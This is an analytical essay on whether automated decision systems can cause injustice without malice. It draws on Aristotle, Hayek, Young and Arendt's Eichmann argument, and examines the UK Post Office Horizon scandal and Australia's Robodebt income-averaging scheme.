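# Whether Delegating Moral Judgment to Automated Systems Can Cause Injustice Without Malice

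## What the claim says and the terms it needs

In this report, an automated decision system is any software that makes or recommends decisions about people, whether it uses a fixed rule, a statistical score or a language model. Governments, companies and armed forces use these systems to calculate how much benefit claimants must repay, rank job applicants, estimate whether arrested people will return to court, and propose targets for attack.

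Some questions are factual, such as whether a payment arrived and when. Others call for moral judgment, which means deciding what a person deserves or owes, or what others may do to them. People hand such judgments to software in two ways. Delegation means arranging in advance for a system to settle a question that a person would otherwise have to judge, as when a ministry decides that from July a program will set the debts that caseworkers used to set. Deference happens one case at a time, when someone such as a caseworker is free to disagree with the system's output but accepts it without judging the case.

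The claim under examination is that delegating moral judgment to automated systems can cause injustice without malice. Two common beliefs stand in its way. One is that an injustice must have an unjust person behind it, and the other is that a machine, having no will of its own, cannot be that person. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1961, gave the best-known reason for doubting that great wrongs need wicked motives. The claim breaks into three conditions, and a case supports it only by meeting all of them:

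1. There was an injustice.
2. Delegation or deference helped to cause it.
3. It needed no malicious intent, that is, nobody had to act in order to harm or wrong someone.

The word "can" makes this a claim about possibility, so one clear case would establish it, and no number of well-run systems would refute it. It does not imply that automated decisions are usually unjust or that officials working alone do better. An opponent has to show that no case could meet all three conditions, either because injustice requires malice by definition or because the software never makes a difference.

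The second condition is met if the injustice would not have happened, or would have affected fewer people or lasted a shorter time, had a person judged each case. If a clerk turns away every applicant from a disliked neighbourhood, and would have done so without the computer, the condition is not met. The software need not be the only cause, and it never is, because somebody bought it and somebody acted on its output.

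The word "needed" in the third condition is important. Large organisations employ thousands of people, and a few of them will bear grudges, but their presence does not defeat the claim. The claim would fail in a given case if the wrong could not have happened with people who wished no one harm in the same posts.

### Five degrees of fault

"Without malice" covers much conduct that is still blameworthy. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a model statute on which many US states drew, grades the guilty mind as purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. This report replaces purpose with malice and adds blameless ignorance at the bottom, which gives five levels: malice, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and blameless ignorance.

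Suppose a council housing official receives a computer printout that lists a tenant as £4,000 behind on her rent, although she has paid it. The official starts eviction proceedings, and the tenant loses her flat.

- Malice: the official wants the tenant out because he dislikes her, and the printout gives him the means.
- Knowledge: he bears her no ill will, but he has seen the bank record and knows that the figure is false. He goes ahead because his manager wants the file closed by Friday.
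- Recklessness: two colleagues have told him that the program sometimes drops payments. It occurs to him that this may be such a case, and he signs without looking.
- Negligence: he has heard of no fault and suspects none. The tenant's letter, with her receipts attached, lies unopened in the file, where a careful official would have read it.
- Blameless ignorance: he reads her letter, asks the bank and compares the records. The bank's own file contains the same error, and no reasonable check would have exposed it.

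The tenant loses her home in every version of the story, but her complaint against the official differs, and the third condition excludes only the first version. A critic can fairly object that this makes the claim too easy to establish, since hardly anyone doubts that reckless officials do injustice. We can meet this objection by recording how much the official was at fault, as well as the absence of malice. A case involving reckless officials is mostly evidence about those officials, whereas the same result from careful people is evidence about the arrangement in which they worked, which would be the more surprising finding.

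Whether a person acts with malice or only with knowledge of the harm depends on what he is trying to bring about. In the second version the eviction is a by-product, because the official could close the file just as well if the tenant kept her flat. If he instead needed her gone, say because her complaint would expose faults in a program he recommended, the harm would be his chosen means. He would then be acting in order to harm her, which is malice in the sense used here even if he felt no hatred.

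Lawyers sometimes use "malice" more broadly. Since *R v Cunningham* (1957), English courts have read "maliciously" in older criminal statutes to cover anyone who foresees a harm of the relevant kind and goes ahead anyway. In this sense the reckless official is malicious too, so far fewer cases would meet the third condition. The narrower sense is closer to ordinary speech, and it fits the belief that the claim contradicts, that injustice comes from people who mean harm.

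### Whether injustice needs a wrongdoer

The fifth version of the story is a difficult case for the first condition because, if nobody was even careless, it is unclear whether the tenant suffered an injustice or just bad luck.

The oldest distinction useful here is Aristotle's, between an unjust result and an unjust act, in book 5, chapter 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. To act unjustly, a person must act voluntarily, which means without compulsion and knowing whom the act affects, with what instrument and to what end. Someone who does harm in ignorance brings about something unjust, but acts unjustly only by accident. Aristotle's grades of harm are much like those on the ladder. A harm that nobody could reasonably have expected is a misadventure. One that the agent could have expected but did not intend is a mistake, and its origin lies in the agent. A harm done knowingly but without deliberation,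 in anger for instance, is an act of injustice, and someone who does harm by choice is an unjust person. In chapter 9, Aristotle considers a judge who decides wrongly out of ignorance. By the standard of legal justice the judge has not acted unjustly, but the judgment is still in a sense unjust, which is enough to meet the first condition even on the lowest rung of the ladder.

The economist Friedrich Hayek held in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that only human conduct can be just or unjust. In his view, a state of affairs can be called just or unjust only so far as someone is responsible for causing or allowing it, so a drought is bad but not unjust. Hayek was objecting to the complaint that market incomes are unjust. He argued that those incomes arise from countless exchanges that nobody planned, so there is no distributor whose conduct anyone could condemn.

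Hayek's view still allows for injustice without malice, because it makes injustice depend on responsibility, and a reckless or negligent official is responsible without being malicious. "Allowing" is also a broad word. Hayek contrasted the market with an organisation, which somebody directs for a purpose. A housing department is an organisation, where somebody chose the program and somebody could switch it off. His view does exclude injustice in cases where no one could have known.

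The political philosopher Iris Marion Young replied to this way of thinking in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) with the story of a woman she called Sandy. Sandy is a single mother of two who works in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her rented building to turn it into condominiums, and she has to leave. Flats near her job cost more than she earns, so she spends her savings on a car so she can look further out. The waiting list for a housing subsidy is two years long. She finally finds a small flat, but the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. The people she deals with treat her decently and obey the law.

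Young argues that Sandy's situation is not mere misfortune, because its causes are social (zoning, wages, transport, the rules of the housing market) and people could change them. But she finds no individual or single policy that wronged Sandy. She calls such a case structural injustice, meaning unjust disadvantage that many people produce while acting within accepted rules. She disagrees with Hayek in holding that people do bring about the result, though only jointly. Her account of shared responsibility addresses what each of them should do about it.

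It matters whether Sandy's position is unjust or just bad, because a victim of injustice can demand repair as a right, while a victim of misfortune can only hope for help. A follower of Hayek can answer that her position is bad and that a decent society would help her, but that calling it unjust adds only emotion. Yet if a government program leaves thousands of people with debts they never owed, they want repair as a right, and it would be odd if they first had to prove that someone was careless.

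So the three thinkers can agree about most automated injustice. When somebody was at least negligent, Hayek can identify a responsible person, Aristotle can identify an unjust result, and Young doesn't need a culprit. They would disagree when nobody was to blame. Aristotle would find an unjust result without an unjust act, Hayek would find a misfortune, and Young's verdict would depend on whether the loss came from rules and practices that people could have arranged differently.

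A further argument about software is that a machine cannot wrong anyone because it is not a moral agent. The philosopher Deborah Johnson defends the premise in *Computer Systems* (2006), arguing that a moral agent must be able to intend its acts and that computers have no mental states with which to intend anything. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders disagree in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue that a program that interacts with its surroundings, changes state by itself and adapts can count as a source of good or evil without having a mind, although they do not hold it responsible.

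If Johnson is right, the rent program did not wrong the tenant, any more than a falling roof tile wrongs a passer-by. To conclude that nobody wronged the tenant, we would also have to assume that the program was the only candidate, but a person signed the papers, a manager set the Friday deadline and a department bought the software. Aristotle anticipated the point in chapter 9. He says that lifeless things, a hand, or a servant under orders may in a sense kill and yet do not act unjustly, which leaves open whether the person who moved the hand did. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to call for blame although no person meets the conditions for it. Whether such gaps exist is a separate dispute.

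### Where the judgment sits in the software

If moral judgment has been delegated to a program, some part of the program must contain it, and that part differs among the three kinds of system.

In a fixed-rule system, a programmer writes a condition and the computer applies it to every file. A council might have its housing software issue a notice once a tenant's arrears reach eight weeks' rent. The software does the arithmetic, but choosing eight weeks is a moral judgment because it decides how far a tenant may fall behind before the landlord may threaten to evict her. A twelve-week threshold would spare some households the notice and cost the council some income. Whoever set the threshold may or may not have weighed those effects, and no official who later handles a file has to think about them.

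To produce a statistical score, a program finds which combinations of features went with some outcome in past records, then estimates how likely or how large that outcome will be for each new person. The outcome that the designers choose to predict is the target variable, and this choice often involves a judgment that is easy to miss. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest medical need, but its target variable was future cost, for which records were readily available. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra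 help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The disparity could arise without anyone disliking Black patients, because the program's design treated money spent as equivalent to need. A score usually needs a cut-off as well, so a threshold tends to return at the end.

A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to instructions in ordinary language, so the instruction is one possible source of injustice. Prosecutors in England and Wales must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their own case or help the defence, and the government plans to modernise how they do this. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, a legal commentary on those plans, imagines a fraud investigation with five million documents. A reviewer instructs an AI system to identify evidence relating to knowledge of the fraud. The system returns documents containing words such as "scheme"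 and "fake", but misses a dull email that would help the accused and whose importance is clear only alongside the rest of the evidence. The instruction covers only part of what the duty of fairness to the accused requires. The example is hypothetical, and the commentary does not measure how often this happens. It argues that human judgment remains when AI is used, but moves into prompts, instructions and criteria, and into the developer's choices about training data and ranking, which the prosecutor may have no means of inspecting.

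The kinds also differ in how easily an outsider can find the judgment. Anyone with access to a written rule can read its threshold and argue about it. Finding a target variable usually requires technical documentation. An instruction to a language model may be easy to read and still do little to determine the outcome, because its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

### A fact taken on trust: the Horizon case

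Accepting a computer's output as fact differs from letting it decide what someone deserves, but the first can lead to the second. A prominent example is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, supplied by a company now known as Fujitsu. The Post Office began installing it in September 1999 and finished by early 2002. Postmasters, who run branches under contract with the Post Office, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the accounts recorded a shortfall. Bugs sometimes created shortfalls when no money was missing.

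Horizon's only part in sending people to prison was to produce that figure. Investigators took it as proof of a real loss, and then took the loss as proof of theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales, the Post Office itself brought the prosecutions, from 2000 to 2013, and courts convicted. Nobody had assigned Horizon to decide who was a thief, and it was hardly an automated decision system by the definition above. Prosecutors, magistrates and juries still made the moral judgment, but they deferred to Horizon on whether money was missing, and once they had accepted that it was, they had little left to judge.

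The law encouraged reliance on computer records. Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A postmaster who doubted the computer's figure therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records.

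Outside the criminal courts, the Post Office also used Horizon data to hold postmasters liable under their contracts, and it maintained in each case that the loss was real. This was closer to delegation than the criminal cases were, because Horizon's output in practice determined what a postmaster owed.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published one volume of its final report. It finds that many hundreds of people were wrongfully convicted and that the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for illusory losses. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* gives approximately 1,000 convictions, a figure taken from the volume, while the broadcaster LBC gives more than 700 convicted branch managers. The Independent article also reports that Williams saw a "real possibility" of a causal link between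 Horizon and 13 suicides. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams attributed the harm to "misplaced reliance" on the system's accuracy. The case meets the first two conditions on any of the views above.

The third is harder. Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show false gains and losses, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as it was in use. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concludes that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version could err, and that for practical purposes the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The Inquiry finds more firmly that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew the 2010 replacement could err.

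Their fault depends on what they knew. A person who prosecutes a postmaster knowing that the system sometimes reports false losses, but not knowing that this postmaster is innocent, is reckless. A person who merely should have known about the false losses is negligent. The second rung of the ladder requires knowing that a particular shortfall was false. If anyone sought a conviction they knew to be wrong in order to protect Horizon's reputation, they used the postmaster's ruin as a means, which is malice. Volume 1 does not settle which of these descriptions fits whom. It leaves the evidence about knowledge to later volumes, and the law forbids the inquiry to rule on criminal or civil liability. It does describe "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by both institutions.

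The Post Office (2025) responded with an apology from its chair, Nigel Railton, who called the scandal "not one event" and described choices made by many people over two decades. An institution under criticism has an interest in spreading responsibility this widely, but his account is plausible for many of the people involved. A juror who trusted the figures could contribute to a conviction without ill will, as could an auditor who had never heard of a bug. It remains unclear whether the prosecutions could have continued for so long without deliberate concealment by people higher up, and the answer determines whether Horizon meets the third condition.

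The answer is some way off. On 8 July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the five remaining volumes would appear together and that he was "still some months away" from finishing. Warning letters had gone to the people and institutions criticised in Volumes 2 and 3 so that they could respond before publication. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* for LBC that the police gave an update on their own investigation later that year. Detectives had interviewed under caution 12 of the 15 suspects, who were drawn from a pool of more than 50 persons of interest. They had earlier estimated that files for charging decisions would be ready in late 2027 or early 2028, but that assumed a team of 210, and they had 135.

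Compensation has moved faster than efforts to assign blame. By 30 September 2026, the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon, including Capture, which was probably faulty too. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry initially assumed that the version of Horizon in use since 2017 was more robust than earlier ones, but it now warns that evidence from Fujitsu and serving postmasters may not fully support that assumption.

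## Eichmann and Arendt's argument about thoughtlessness

The Horizon inquiry has not yet reported what the people who prosecuted postmasters knew and wanted. Historians and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years over the same questions about Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps. Israel captured him in Argentina in 1960, tried him in Jerusalem in 1961 and hanged him in 1962. Arendt covered the trial for *The New Yorker* and turned her articles into the book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963).

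Arendt saw Eichmann as a man who talked in clichés and apologised that officialese was his only language, rather than the perverted sadist the prosecution described. During months of questioning by a Jewish police captain, he repeatedly explained why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, and he seemed to expect sympathy. He also told the captain about Storfer, a representative of Vienna's Jewish community with whom he had worked for years. Storfer was in Auschwitz and had asked to see him. Eichmann visited and told him that it was rotten luck and that nobody could get him out, but that he could sweep the gravel paths instead of doing heavy labour. Eichmann remembered the meeting as a great inner joy, although Storfer was dead six weeks later, apparently shot.

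Arendt attributed "thoughtlessness" to Eichmann, by which she meant that he failed to consider what he was doing from the standpoint of the people it affected. She did not think that he was stupid or that the crimes were ordinary. Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015) points out that her phrase "the banality of evil" referred only to this thoughtlessness.

### The argument in steps

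Arendt never set out her argument formally, and in the postscript that she added to her book for the revised edition of 1965 she said she was offering a lesson and not a theory. She took up responsibility in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964) and the link between thinking and conscience in *Thinking and Moral Considerations* (1971). Together, the three works support this reconstruction:

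1. People can do their part in a great wrong without hatred, cruelty or any aim beyond their own careers.
2. Such people may be intelligent and know the rules well. What they lack is the habit of thinking about what they are doing, above all from the standpoint of those it affects.
3. Rules and respectable values cannot make up for this, because a society can exchange them for others, and the new rules may command the wrong.
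4. Thinking can hold people back, because those who examine their own conduct have to go on living with whoever did it.
5. Thinking takes no special intelligence or education, so we can expect it of any adult.
6. An adult who carries out a policy supports it, even if he calls this obedience.

Conclusion: people without evil motives can help to bring about great wrongs by failing to think, and they are responsible for what they do.

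Arendt used "thinking" to mean the silent conversation that people have with themselves, an idea she took from Socrates. A bureaucrat may excel at calculating and solving problems without thinking in this sense. In *Responsibility and Judgment*, a collection of her later essays and lectures, she says that people can walk away from others they disagree with but not from themselves, so anyone who commits murder must live with a murderer. According to Arendt, the few Germans who refused to take part in the regime's crimes had asked whether they could still live with themselves afterwards.

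Judging means deciding a particular case without a ready-made rule. The official in the earlier example, who sends every tenant a notice at eight weeks' arrears, only has to count the weeks. To judge, the official would have to ask whether to threaten this tenant, whose employer has failed to pay her, and imagine how the notice will look to her. For Arendt, thinking prepares the way for judging by loosening the hold of accepted rules, but it does not determine what to do instead.

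The third premise matters most for automated systems, since software is very good at applying rules consistently. The fourth is the weakest. Arendt's teacher Martin Heidegger, one of the century's most celebrated thinkers, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. She could reply that philosophical brilliance is not the self-examination she had in mind. But if we count only thinking that leads people to refuse to take part, the premise becomes true by definition. She was more cautious in 1971, when she asked whether the habit of thinking might be one of the things that keep people from doing evil.

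### Why thoughtlessness is no excuse

Modern criminal law generally assumes that a crime requires an intention to do wrong, and Eichmann claimed that he had never hated Jews or wanted to kill anyone. At the end of her book, Arendt wrote the speech she thought the judges should have made to him. In it, the judges accept, for the sake of argument, that only misfortune had made him a willing instrument of mass murder, but they still find him guilty because he had carried out the policy and therefore supported it.

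Arendt also rejected the plea that anyone in Eichmann's place would have done the same, comparing it to a criminal pointing to the crime statistics and saying that somebody had to commit that day's offences. In the 1964 essay she proposed that courts ask defendants why they gave their support instead of why they obeyed, because, she argued, only children obey and what is called obedience in an adult is consent.

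Arendt wrote that Eichmann acted in circumstances that made it "well-nigh impossible" for him to know or feel that he was doing wrong, so blaming him for failing to recognize it seems harsh. She answered that a few people from every walk of life had managed to refuse, and that they were no cleverer than the rest. This proves that refusal was possible, but it does not fully resolve the difficulty, because a standard that so few people met is demanding to apply to everyone.

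Arendt accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse. A benefits officer who cannot change a computer's result might claim it, although Arendt would then ask why the officer stayed in the job.

Arendt called bureaucracy "the rule of nobody". Every official must be replaceable, and officials routinely pass responsibility to one another. A tyrant's subjects at least know whose decision ruined them, but under the rule of nobody, Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970), no one is left to answer for what is done, which makes it the most tyrannical government of all. She meant this as a description of how such a government works and would not let a defendant use it to escape blame. A court, she said, turns the cogs of such a system back into human beings by asking each of them what he did.

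### The evidence from Argentina

Eichmann may have been very different from the man Arendt described. In her last book, *The Life of the Mind* (1978), she still maintained that he had shown no sign of firm ideological convictions. The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth argues in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011; English translation 2014) that he was a convinced Nazi who deceived both the court and Arendt.

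Stangneth's main evidence is what Eichmann said while he was free. In Argentina in the 1950s he gave long interviews to Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former Nazi collaborator, often with other Nazis in the room. The surviving memoirs and transcripts run to more than 1,300 pages, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013). Arendt had seen only part of this material, chiefly the extracts in *Life* magazine and seventy pages of Eichmann's notes. Eichmann told Sassen that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews, according to a passage from Stangneth's book quoted by Chapman University. *Der Spiegel* (2011) quotes him as saying that he was "no ordinary recipient of orders" but part of the thought process, and an idealist.

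Arendt knew that Eichmann had made remarks like these. She reported his boast that he would jump into his grave laughing because he had five million deaths on his conscience, and put it down to bragging. Bragging explains the Sassen interviews less well, because Sassen and his friends hoped to show that the Holocaust was invented or exaggerated, and Eichmann was telling them what they did not want to hear. In Jerusalem he was on trial for his life and had every reason to appear a dull functionary, so the shallowness Arendt observed in court may have been his defence strategy.

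His conduct supports the same conclusion. He told the police that he had hoped for a post in the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile units that carried out mass shootings in the East. When Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered an end to the deportations in 1944, Eichmann was slow to comply and sometimes disobeyed. Arendt explained this as loyalty to the law, since Eichmann regarded Hitler's will as the law and Himmler's order broke it. But a man who cared only about promotion would have tried to please Himmler.

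Arendt's defenders, including the political theorist Seyla Benhabib in *Who's On Trial, Eichmann or Arendt?* (2014), reply that a person can be both fanatical and thoughtless. An ideology can supply clichés just as an office manual can, and a man who repeats them need never consider his victims' point of view. This reply may well support Arendt's diagnosis of thoughtlessness, but it does not support her claim that Eichmann had no motives beyond his career. If he wanted the Jews dead, he acted with malice, whether or not he had thought about it. On the present evidence, Stangneth's account of his motives is more convincing than Arendt's.

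### Milgram's volunteers

Stanley Milgram's psychology experiments at Yale University once seemed to provide independent support for Arendt's argument. Milgram recruited men, telling them it was a study of memory. An experimenter instructed each of them to give another man a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the last switch, labelled 450 volts. He later argued that people in this position come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes, and he thought the experiments supported Arendt's argument.

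In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith argue for another explanation, that the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific project. Milgram had run many versions of the study, with very different results. Reicher and his colleagues asked people to estimate how far each version would lead volunteers to identify with the experimenter or with the man receiving the shocks. More volunteers had continued in the versions that people thought would make them identify more with the experimenter.

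The effects of the experimenter's wording also count against the idea that volunteers obeyed blindly. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts in a fixed order. The second was that the experiment required him to continue. Only the fourth, that he had no other choice, was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2009, nobody who heard the fourth prompt continued. This evidence is limited because anyone who heard that prompt had already resisted three times. But Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) gave each participant only one kind of prompt, in a milder task, and the appeal to the experiment again worked better than the order.

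This reading fits Arendt's view that what we call obedience is really support. It fits less well with her account of thoughtlessness, since many volunteers agonised over what they were doing and continued because they believed in the research.

The volunteers who believed the shocks were real knowingly caused pain, but pain was not their goal, and they would presumably have been happy to advance science without it. If Stangneth is right, Eichmann's cause was the destruction of the Jews, so he could not have served it without doing harm. Willing commitment to a cause therefore involves malice only when harming people is part of the cause or a chosen means to it. An official devoted to saving public money is more like Milgram's volunteers than like Eichmann.

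### What survives without Eichmann

The Holocaust could not have met the third condition, whatever Eichmann was like, because its planners set out to kill. Even as Arendt describes him, Eichmann knew where the trains were going, which puts him no lower than the second rung of the ladder of fault. At most, his trial could have shown that people who intend a great wrong can find helpers who do not share their hatred.

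*German Railroads/Jewish Souls* (1976) provides better evidence for this narrower point. In it, the historian Raul Hilberg, on whose earlier work Arendt relied, studied how the German railways charged for the deportations. They billed the authorities at the ordinary one-way third-class fare, with children under ten at half price and a discount for groups of at least 400. The fare tables don't show what the clerks felt, and some of them were surely antisemites. But working out the price required no hatred, only the ability to read the tables.

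Several of Arendt's premises never depended on Eichmann. A society can replace its moral rules, as Germany did, and people who carry out a policy support it. Paul Formosa notes in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises* that she had described thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon in *The Human Condition* (1958), before the trial. This helps her argument because the idea did not rest on one man's performance in court, but it also raises the suspicion that she saw in Eichmann what she expected to find.

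Arendt's argument explains how decent or indifferent people can take part in an injustice. It does not give a case in which all three conditions hold, so the evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

### Who fails to think when a computer decides

Arendt wrote almost nothing about automated decisions. In the 1965 postscript to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she warned that people in a future automated economy might be tempted to exterminate everyone below a certain intelligence quotient, but there she feared societies that regard some of their members as superfluous.

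Later writers have applied Arendt's ideas to software. The comparison is about how people take part in a wrong without considering it, and it does not equate a false debt or a lost job with genocide. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) applies her phrase to artificial intelligence and also warns against equating such harms with genocide.

In *AI ethics and the banality of evil* (2021), Payman Tajalli compares the machine itself to Eichmann, arguing that AI systems which follow ethical codes chosen and programmed by people are "Eichmanns destined to commit evil". He argues that intelligence is not enough for ethical decisions, so designers should build in thinking as a precondition of deciding and aim to avoid wrong decisions. His argument draws on Arendt's third premise, that following rules cannot replace thinking. "Destined" is too strong,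 because a machine with a harmless rule and a simple task may never do any harm. More seriously, thoughtlessness is a fault only in someone who could have thought. Arendt's thinkers refrain from wrongdoing because they dread living with themselves as wrongdoers, but a program that compares rent arrears with a threshold has no self and so cannot feel that dread.

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and some object to instructions. This looks more like the silent conversation that Arendt described, but written reasoning alone cannot show whether anything in the model has to live with the result.

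Calling the machine an Eichmann can also excuse the people who made it. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, quoted in the Carnegie Council article, uses "moral outsourcing" for the habit of blaming an algorithm for what its makers did, and observes that nobody would talk about "my racist toaster".

The operator is a more plausible candidate. Benoît Heilbrunn describes one in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (2026), an unrefereed paper from ESCP Business School. A manager assesses her staff with a dashboard that combines productivity figures, attendance records and customer feedback. The software recommends classing one employee as underperforming, and she agrees. When someone challenges the decision, she cites the indicators and offers no judgment of her own. Her deference resembles Arendt's thoughtlessness because she never asks how the decision looks to the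 employee. But Eichmann knew what would happen to the people he deported, whereas the manager may believe that the software's assessment is accurate. She may have failed to check the facts as much as she failed to imagine the employee's position.

Heilbrunn argues more broadly that organisations are replacing accountability with auditability. A decision is auditable if an inspector can reconstruct its steps, and accountable if someone behind it can justify it and answer for the consequences. He claims that such a person becomes harder to find as organisations record more, but his examples are imaginary and he measures neither trend. The Horizon case suggests that records can also help to hold people to account. Postmasters struggled to challenge the figures partly because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records. Heilbrunn's distinction is still useful because a complete log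 may show that everyone followed the procedure without showing who should defend the result.

Designers often fit Arendt's account better than operators do, because they decide in advance how the system will treat people they never meet. The health program described earlier used past spending as a measure of medical need. Anyone who had considered that choice from the standpoint of a sick patient on whom the health system had spent little might have spotted the mistake. If the designers did not consider it, their failure was thoughtlessness in Arendt's sense, and it required no dislike of the patients. Some designers do consider such effects but misjudge them, which is a different kind of error.

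An automated system can also produce rule by nobody without anyone being thoughtless. A careful designer may build a tool to advise experienced caseworkers and assume that they will catch unusual cases, while careful caseworkers may assume that the designer has tested the tool on such cases. Each thinks carefully about their own part, but no one judges the case of the tenant whose wages came late. Arendt treated rule by nobody and thoughtlessness together because she found both in Eichmann's office. Where rule by nobody occurs without thoughtlessness, telling individuals to think harder will not be enough, because someone must also have the task of judging the case.

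Lisa Herzog considers what is lost when nobody has that task. In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), she contrasts algorithmic decisions with three of Arendt's ideas. Plurality means that people meet as distinct individuals and as equals. Natality is the human ability to begin something new, and judgment involves imagining how a matter looks to others. Herzog argues that software that sorts people by patterns in past data leaves less room for all three, and that this would be a loss even if the software were unbiased. She gives the example of a hiring program that rejects some applicants before interview. The employer never learns how they would have performed, so their performance can't be used to correct the program.

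Herzog identifies a loss to democratic life, which is not in itself an injustice to a particular person. A critic can add that many offices had little plurality or judgment before they had computers, and Herzog herself accepts that people make many decisions in quite different ways. It is therefore fair to compare the software with whatever it replaced.

Even a rigid office, though, had people who could refuse. Arendt thought this mattered a great deal, because every regime needs the support of many people and loses power when enough of them withdraw it. A ministry that automates its demands for repayment no longer needs hundreds of clerks to agree to send them. Automation removes the clerks who would have objected to a cruel or mistaken demand, as well as any who would have enjoyed sending it.

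## Robodebt: debts raised by averaging income

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits under the name Centrelink, wanted to recover overpayments from people who had declared less pay than they earned. Its compliance officers had previously investigated such cases one at a time. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview, which explains how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

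### How a year's pay became a debt

The process had five steps:

1. The department obtained from the Australian Taxation Office the pay that employers had reported for each person over a financial year.
2. A program compared this figure with the earnings that the person had declared while on benefit.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and told them to go online and explain.
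4. If the person did not reply, gave no explanation that the department accepted, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had named. This was often the whole year.
5. For each fortnight on benefit, the program worked out how much benefit the averaged income would have allowed. If the person had received more, the difference became a debt.

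This simplified example uses invented figures. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights, she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the program divides this by 26.

| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
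|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | A$500 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged pay | none claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | A$450 |

On an income of A$1,000, the benefit is A$500 minus half of A$900, which leaves A$50. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and the department bills her for A$5,850. The real scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing her bill to A$6,435. She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight she claimed for.

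Now suppose that a man earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, and hid his earnings while drawing A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the last 13. His employer would also report A$26,000, and the program would also produce a debt of A$5,850, this time correctly. Because the annual totals are the same, somebody has to find out when each claimant worked to tell the honest one from the dishonest one.

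Many benefit recipients have earnings like the woman's. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who advised the Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax and academic years do not coincide. The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person earned each fortnight, so that people would get help in the weeks when they needed it. Averaging defeated that purpose by counting income in those weeks that people had earned in others.

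People who cooperated could also end up with a false debt. Some logged on, saw that their employer's figure matched what they had earned that year, and confirmed it. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread that income over fortnights in which they had not worked.

### Who had to find the evidence

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax data with declared earnings, but a mismatch only prompted an officer to review the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, required the employer to provide payment details. Under Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

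Recipients now had to find the evidence. The scheme reached back about five years, although the department's own website had advised people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online, because the predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. Many letters went to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could expect to raise debts against most of the rest by averaging their income. By late January 2017 it had raised debts this way against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

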